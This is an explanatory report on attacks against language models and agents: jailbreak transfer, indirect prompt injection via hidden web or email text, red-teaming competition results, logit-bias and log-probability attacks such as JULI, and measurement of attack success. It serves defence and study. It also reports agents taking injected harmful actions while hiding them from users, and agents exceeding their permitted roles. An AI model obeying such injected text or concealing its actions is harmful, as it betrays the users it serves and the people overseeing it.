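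For PAIR, DrAttack and one other method, the average ratio was above 1, so the prompts worked better on the new models than on the ones they were written for. A prompt that fails against a well-protected model may still work on a weaker one, so access to a strong model can help someone attack a less protected one. It is much less certain that prompts written for weaker models would work on stronger ones, because all three of the new models were small. LLM-Adaptive transferred best to these models, but it almost always failed against o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even when aimed directly at them.

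A model may also resist jailbreaks less well in products built on it than in chat tests. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with software tools, are significantly easier to jailbreak than the model alone. In one set of experiments it covers, turning a model into a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

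## What is prompt injection, and how often does it succeed?

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in a web page, an email or a file, and they take effect when someone's AI assistant reads it. Strangers can therefore attack an agent that browses the web or handles email without ever talking to it.

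Attackers already use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

### The attacker and the victim

In indirect injection, text from a third party redirects the assistant after the user has asked for something ordinary, so the victim is usually the user. Jailbreaks are attacks by the user, and they mostly harm other people.

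Refusal training offers little protection against prompt injection, because the injected action may be harmless in itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message in the inbox tells the assistant to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant should mark emails as read when the user asks, so the action gives it no reason to refuse. To resist the attack, it has to notice that the instruction came from the marketing message and not from the user.

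Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. A direct injection that makes a model break its developer's rules is also a jailbreak. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user talks a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records. An indirect injection can also contain a jailbreak if the attacker wants something the model would refuse to do for anyone. Attackers use many of the same techniques for both, including false framing, threats and promises of reward.

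### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise a report about a town's parks. The report's author has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads it to finish with a remark about tulips. The application joins three pieces of text end to end: the developer's standing instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and the document *d*. It puts markers between them to show where each begins. The probability of a summary *y* is, as for any answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities:

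*P*(*y* | *s*, *u*, *d*) = Πₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *s*, *u*, *d*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

*s*, *u* and *d* all enter the formula in the same way. Training can teach the model to treat *d* as material to summarise, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. If the hidden sentence makes a remark about tulips probable enough, the summary will end with one, and the user, who never saw the white letters, may believe the report discusses tulips.

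The same weakness is more serious in agents. An agent calls a tool by writing text in a set format, and the surrounding software then carries out the call. If the assistant in this example could also send email, a hidden sentence could make it more likely to write the call that sends a message.

The markers between the pieces help, but an attacker can write text that imitates them. Dziemian and colleagues found that imitating formatting was among the more effective strategies against both GPT and Claude models.

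### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost 30 years old. If a careless website pastes a visitor's text into a query written in SQL, the language for querying databases, the visitor can type SQL commands that read or change the whole database. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

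In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues against comparing the two. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such difference to enforce. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and worries that engineers who assume otherwise will rely on protections that do not work.

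David C suggests viewing the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally repair such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so the designer's task is to limit what a confused model can do. If the model has access to tools, the designer should assume that an attacker could do as much damage through it as they could by using the tools directly. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

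He also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. It peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few of them had dealt with the risk. Safer defaults came only after a decade of data leaks. Developers are now adding generative AI to most kinds of software in much the same way.

By this argument, a model alone cannot be guaranteed to resist every prompt injection, but the share of attacks that succeed could in principle fall very low. Researchers have measured this rate mainly through public competitions.

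### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 frontier models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a rule for the agent and a definition of what counted as breaking it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed each submission, and experts from the institute heard appeals.

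Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario. The study also compares direct and indirect injection, and the average success rates there are higher than 3.4%, at least partly because they are calculated per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
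|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| A harmful objective that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | Not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect injection succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was to make the model take an action. Participants chose where to spend their effort, so some of the gap may reflect easier scenarios, but the gap is large and appears in every category that included both kinds of attack.

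The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o, but its resistance to attacks was not proportionally better. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had almost no effect on o3-mini.

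### Injections that the user never notices

Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, used only indirect injection and set attackers a harder goal. They had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because people tend to read an agent's answer and not the long record of its tool calls. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a language model judged whether the answer concealed it.

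In the first round, in late 2025, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate (0.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (8.5%). Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.8%) than against those that controlled a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

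These percentages understate how often agents took the harmful action, because they count only attempts where the agent's answer also passed a test for concealment, meaning it gave the user no clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 passed in only 23.7% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action roughly four times as often as its 0.5% suggests.

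Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But the researchers also note that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Because the rates average over participants with very different levels of skill, an expert with the same information could exceed them. Most of the models had extended reasoning turned off, which may have affected their resistance.

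Attacks that beat strong models also worked widely on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The researchers infer that it exploits something common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

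The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than any Google model in the competition. The attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the 13 competing models, though, general ability was only weakly correlated with robustness (*r* = −0.31, not statistically significant), and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It has also organised a three-week bug bounty, with prizes for finding injections that work on agents as companies deploy them. This should remove some of the arena's artificial conditions.

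### The figures in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's cards have contained some of the most detailed figures. The table gives results that VentureBeat and The Decoder reported from these cards. Where the attacker had several attempts, a success means at least one worked.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
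|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
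| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

How often prompt injection succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attacker usually succeeded eventually.

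The results for Opus 4.6 also show how success builds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Some targets probably failed within a few attempts while others resisted all 200. The average success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular agent would fare against a persistent attacker.

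Newer models do much better on some of these tests. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that analysed the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding agents, apparently as a share of attempts, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Later, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

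Attack success rates on the ART benchmark have also fallen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 0.1% for a single attempt on that model and near zero even after 100, compared with about 18% for a single attempt on Opus 4.6. Models have clearly improved since 2025, when most failed in nearly every scenario within ten to 100 attempts. Some of the improvement may apply only to attacks from that period, since Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date.

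Progress has varied across tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that its coding and computer-use safety scores fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

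OpenAI's results show the same pattern as the 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when the attack came directly through chat and higher rates when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

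These figures can't be used to rank the developers because their tests differed. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's tools and its own browser test, while OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 with an internal test of connected services. Meta had no system card for a closed model. The figures also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic has already followed these models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

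### Training, detection and marking

One defence, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from web pages or tools has no authority of its own. The model trains on conflicts between these levels and learns to continue the original task as if the lower-ranking instruction were not there.

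The drawback is that people sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document. A programmer may ask an agent to install software by following the steps in its manual, and a model that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't do this. Training therefore has to teach the model to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection, was tested in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

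Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. According to David C, Microsoft found that this makes injection harder. Detectors, which are often classifiers like those that screen for misuse, look for injected instructions and block them. They add computation and can block harmless documents, such as an article about prompt injection. David C advises against detectors that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Dziemian and colleagues write that adaptive attacks have broken defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

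### Limited permissions and user confirmation

The other defences limit the damage when the model follows the wrong person's instructions. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two programmers. An assistant reading email from strangers could then use only the tools that those strangers could use themselves. The rule is simple and does not depend on detecting attacks, but it removes much of the convenience of an assistant that can read a message and act on it straight away.

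*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested limited permissions alongside other defences in a system of six agents that pass messages to one another, so an injection that reaches one agent can spread to the rest. Despite instructions in the system prompt, two thirds of the agents exceeded their permitted role in at least one test, and indirect injection through tools succeeded on 43% of attempts. Nandy then gave each agent only the tools its role required, cleaned the text that passed between agents, signed messages to show where they came from and monitored the traffic for anomalies. Together these measures cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Limiting the tools completely stopped agents from gaining privileges through one another, while the other measures only reduced the attacks they targeted. The tests covered one system and 14 types of attack listed in advance,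 so the 4.2% may not hold against new types of attack.

A service can also ask the user before it does anything risky. Blockchain News describes a ChatGPT feature called Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees what the agent would transmit and has to approve it, or the service blocks the action. Each confirmation interrupts work the user wanted to delegate, and people who see many of them tend to approve without reading. Confirmation also protects only against actions the developer thought to include, and few services would ask before marking an email as read.

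### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the structure of the software to stop outside text from choosing an agent's actions. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise the parks report and send the summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but never the report. It writes a short plan in code: open the report, get a summary, send it to the colleague.
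2. A quarantined model reads the report and returns the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before every action it checks that record against security rules, and it can stop or ask the user if, for instance, the recipient's address came from the report.

A hidden sentence in the report cannot add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the report. This is close to what a parameterised query does for a database. The model still can't separate instructions from data, as David C argued, but the software around it can do so for the actions it controls.

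On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against injection, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Someone also has to write the security rules, and the design is less suited to tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. CaMeL also does not protect the content of the summary. The quarantined model can still obey the sentence about tulips, and the colleague would then receive a summary that mentions them.

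Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that model training is not enough and call for designs that isolate untrusted text from an agent's decisions. David C likewise prioritizes fixed, conventional controls over trying to keep malicious text from reaching the model. He adds that attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds.

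### Whether developers expect to solve it

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" at a London conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Anthropic is more optimistic about Opus 5, which it describes as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, because a very low success rate is still not a guarantee. Anthropic's description may not apply to other software, however. A business that builds an agent on Opus 5 chooses its own tools, permissions and filters, and the results for Opus 4.6 suggest how much the same model's resistance can vary between settings.

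## What is logit-bias manipulation, and does it still work on commercial models?

Logit-bias manipulation exploits the probabilities a model computes for its next token, whereas most jailbreaks and prompt injections work through the text the model reads. The attacker uses API settings, or the probabilities the API reports, to make a refusal less likely without having to deceive or persuade the model. The best published results against commercial models are for Google's Gemini 2.5 family. These results are unlikely to carry over directly to newer models from Google and Anthropic, which no longer offer the features the attack needs.

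### Ordinary uses

Logit bias lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. A company that wants only "yes" or "no" from a model can favour those two words, and a publisher can stop the model from using a particular term. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several other legitimate uses, such as imitating fine-tuning without changing the model.

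Some interfaces also report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. A certain token has a log-probability of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative values. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud platform with an example in which the model classified a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. It chose "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or about 98%. The next most likely label, "Positive", had −4.8219, or about 0.8%. A business could accept confident labels like this one automatically and send less certain ones to a person. Dong also suggests using log-probabilities for autocomplete and for checking how well retrieved documents support an answer.

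Prefilling, in which the developer writes the opening of the answer, gives more direct control. Anthropic's *Create a Message* illustrates it with a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The developer writes the answer up to the letter, which the model then supplies. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefilling to enforce data formats and skip introductory remarks.

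### The arithmetic of a bias

If *b*ᵢ is the number that the customer adds to the logit of token *i*, softmax becomes

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

Suppose a model is choosing between "tea", with a logit of 2, and "coffee", with a logit of 0. Their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 3 to the logit for "coffee" raises its probability to about 0.73 and lowers that of "tea" to about 0.27. The model still produces the same logits, and the bias changes only the probabilities calculated from them.

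A bias of *b* multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by e*ᵇ*. In this example the factor is e³, or about 20, which raises coffee's odds from roughly 1:7 to almost 3:1. OpenAI's interface accepts values from −100 to 100. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by only 2.7 and a bias of 100 by more than 10⁴³, so the extreme values effectively force or ban a token.

### Why a low score is a weak barrier

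Safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, and much of its effect comes from making the model unlikely to start a response by complying. Logit bias changes the scores of chosen tokens after the model has computed them. If a refusal depends only on those scores, a large enough bias can override it.

An opening written by the developer has an even more direct effect, because it is already there when the model starts writing. It no longer matters how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself.

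Log-probabilities can show a user which tokens ranked just below the most likely one, which the text of a refusal alone does not show. They do not change the model's output.

The logit-bias setting, however, applies the same bias at every step, so a bias strong enough to change the opening can also distort the rest of the answer. A classifier that screens requests may also still recognise the request, because the attacker has no need to disguise it.

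### The 2024 leak

Developers had another reason to restrict these features. Carlini and colleagues showed that logit bias and log-probabilities together disclosed part of the model itself.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the list by a matrix, *W*:

*z* = *W* · *g*

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the versions of Meta's first LLaMA model that the researchers cite have *h* between 4,096 and 8,192. Whatever the prompts, the resulting sets of logits can vary in only *h* independent directions. Anyone who can reconstruct enough complete sets can therefore work out *h* and then the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation. Commercial interfaces did not return complete sets of logits, but users could reconstruct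 them using logit bias and log-probabilities.

The researchers extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. OpenAI had permitted these experiments, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

This attack stole model details rather than jailbreaking the model. It was the first to extract precise information about a deployed model of this kind. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing one layer, but they thought it might help with other attacks.

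The researchers proposed several defences, each with some drawback for customers. Removing logit bias would end its legitimate uses too, though replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of them. A service could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, but this would only make the attack about ten times more expensive, because a slower version works with logit bias alone. Adding noise to the logits would make the model less useful. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces along these lines, which made the attack impossible or more expensive.

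### JULI's results against Gemini

Early jailbreaks that manipulated token probabilities worked mostly on open-weight models, because they needed access that commercial services do not give. LINT, from 2023, used the 500 most likely tokens at each step, but commercial interfaces usually return at most 20. Two methods from 2024, Weak-to-Strong and Emulated Disalignment, relied on related models without safety training, which developers of closed models do not release.

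*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reported an attack that needs only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, without using the interface's logit-bias setting. Wang and colleagues tested it on two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023.

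The results are average scores from an AI judge, not attack success rates. The harm score runs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an answer that fully carries out the harmful request). The researchers added an information score from 0 to 5 because judges often give high harm scores to answers that agree to help but contain little useful information. FLIP is a rival method that disguises the request.

| Method | Flash: harm | Flash: information | Pro: harm | Pro: information |
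|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Supplied opening | 2.09 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| FLIP | 3.13 | 1.33 | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| JULI | 2.52 | 1.74 | 4.19 | 3.19 |

JULI was clearly the strongest method against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Flash, FLIP had the higher harm score, although JULI's answers contained more information.

The average information score of 3.19 is less alarming than the harm score of 4.19. The judge is instructed to give a 3 to answers that meet the request but are unlikely to have severe consequences because they are too simple or incomplete. Some answers could still be much worse than the average. A harm score of 4.19 could mean that most answers were moderately harmful, or that many received a 5 and the rest were refusals, which would be a different level of risk.

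To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 120 answers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The judge's information scores agreed with the human scores at 0.53, almost as well as the two researchers agreed with each other (0.56), but its harm scores agreed at only 0.20. All 120 answers came from small open-weight models, none from Gemini.

Wang and colleagues suggest that JULI did better against Pro because it draws on the target's own knowledge, and a more capable model has more. When they removed the target's probabilities from the calculation, the attack produced mostly gibberish, so the harmful content had come from the target. Their other results give less support to the idea that more capable models are more vulnerable. With full access to open-weight models, JULI's harm score was 4.76 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and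 4.57 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

Part of the case for a wider danger is that, for several models, more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the model's five most likely choices. This figure should be read with caution because many words in any text are easy to predict from the ones before them. But it shows that the five most likely tokens at each step can include most of an answer the model would have refused to write.

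Limiting the list still made the attack less effective. On Llama 3 8B, JULI's information score was 3.05 when it had access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary and 2.21 when it had access to only five. Stronger training reduced the score further. On a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful answers, JULI scored 0.75 with five log-probabilities, compared with 0.41 for no attack.

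Making refusals deeper worked less well. Qi and colleagues had trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, and attacks that supplied such openings failed against it, with a harm score of 1.01. JULI, with full access to the probabilities, scored 4.72 against it, higher than its 4.22 against the ordinary version. A model trained to resist harmful openings can therefore still be vulnerable to someone who can alter its probabilities throughout the answer.

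JULI is good evidence that five log-probabilities were enough to get harmful answers from one strong commercial model of 2025. Wang and colleagues tested no closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is much weaker evidence about commercial models in general.

### What commercial interfaces still offer

Developers' documentation and users' reports from 2026 show which of these features remain. The table omits combinations for which these sources are unclear.

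| Feature | Still available or documented | Rejected, withdrawn or not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | OpenAI, depending on the model | Anthropic, xAI |
| Log-probabilities | OpenAI, depending on the model; Gemini 2.5 | Anthropic; Gemini 3.X |
| Developer-written opening | DeepSeek, Mistral, some older Claude models | Claude 4.6 and later |

OpenAI's position is the least clear. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still described logit bias and offered log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. The page covers models as new as GPT-6 Astra but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which have often rejected both settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. A customer would have to test each model to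 find out which settings it accepts, and the documentation is not evidence that an attack on GPT-6 Astra would work.

Google has only recently moved away from log-probabilities. Dong announced them for Gemini in July 2025, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that log-probabilities had suddenly stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt later asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and a reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that Google had deliberately stopped returning them for the 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

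JULI cannot run as published on the Gemini 3.X models because the information it needs is missing. The forum reply included no reason for the change, so the change may be unrelated to JULI. The change also doesn't make the newer models more resistant to text-only attacks such as FLIP.

Anthropic's reference lists neither logit bias nor log-probabilities, and the company has withdrawn prefilling, which let developers write the start of the model's answer. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to the software company Agno's release notes, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that both models return an error if a developer tries it. The guide recommends system prompt instructions instead, which the model can interpret in light of its safety training.

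Safety may not be the only reason for the withdrawal. In 2025, prefilling already didn't work when Claude used extended thinking. Customers can't turn thinking off in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though the model determines when and how much to think. A developer-written opening is a poor fit for a model that may need to reason before it answers.

Some other companies still let developers write the opening of a model's response. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, documentation for a program that connects to many model providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as allowing this. xAI, which makes Grok, marks logit bias as unsupported in its *Inference API* documentation.

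Restricting a feature is a strong defence against attacks that depend on it. If an interface returns no log-probabilities, for example, an attacker cannot use them to refine an attack. But Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k, which limits the choice to the *k* most likely tokens, could also leak logits over many requests. Newer Claude models restrict these settings too. On Amazon's cloud service, the temperature must be 1 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

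Restrictions on these features also affect legitimate customers. A business that used log-probabilities to decide which answers a person should check needs another measure of confidence, and users on Google's forum asked for the feature back. Control over formatting is easier to replace. OpenAI, for example, offers structured outputs, which make an answer follow a format the customer specifies.

### Open-weight models

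Developers cannot protect open-weight models in this way, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls the step that turns its logits into words. DeepSeek and Mistral have released the weights of many of their models, so withdrawing developer-written openings from their hosted services would do little to protect those models.

Wang and colleagues found that JULI's harm score on Llama 3 8B was 3.12 under the restrictions of a commercial interface and 4.57 with access to the weights. Circuit breakers cut the second score to 3.08, so training can still weaken the attack when the attacker has the weights. However, Emulated Disalignment scored 4.28 against the same defended model. It uses the base version of Llama 3, which is also public and has no safety training.

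## Why do defences that test well fail against an adaptive attacker?

Removing an interface feature reliably stops the attacks that need it, but most defences, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop some attacks and miss others. Researchers therefore measure these defences by attacking them, and they have reported attack success rates near zero for many published defences. Those rates have often risen steeply once someone else adapted an attack to the same defence.

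### What an attack success rate measures

To measure an attack success rate, a tester chooses a set of harmful requests, a budget (how many attempts the attacker gets, and with what access) and a judge that decides which answers count as harmful. The tester also chooses whether to calculate the rate per attempt or per request. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 30 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests, the success rate is 3% per attempt and 20% per request.

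*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons use figures that measure different things. In one of its examples, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the sampling settings and 31% for an optimised suffix. The first method could pick the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, while the second got only one answer.

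The Microsoft team also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with settings that made the answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, the best method had a success rate of 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may come from trying many times.

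Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

### How small chances add up

If attempts were independent, a defence that stops 98% of them would still have about an 87% chance of letting through at least one of 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

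Real attempts are not independent, as the injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. One reason is that some targets are much easier than others. In an extreme case, two requests in every 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but the share of requests that get through stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the chance of success varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected share of requests unblocked after *N* attempts is then

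1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the average chance per attempt is again 2%. But 100 attempts unblock about 52% of requests instead of 87%, and even 1,000 attempts unblock only about 80%.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a request that failed every attempt in a small test can never succeed. Feng and colleagues tested an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly alters the letters of a request. Extrapolating from each request's success rate over 100 attempts predicted that 1,000 attempts would unblock 77% of the requests, while the Beta model predicted 89%. The actual figure was 93%. Which attack looked best also depended on the number of attempts. The random alterations did worse than a specially trained suffix generator on a single attempt, but overtook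 it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

Attempts also depend on one another because attackers learn as they go, which a static test leaves out. A refusal can show them which part of a request triggered it, so the fiftieth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first, though a service that monitors its users may ban the account before then.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, usually public ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, watches the results and revises the attack.

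*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on several defences against prompt injection. On a small Qwen model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against static attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded as much as 50% of the time.

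The paper proposes two explanations. Many defences examine each piece of outside text separately and never check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. In defences that rely on training, the training examples cover too few of the strategies an attacker might use.

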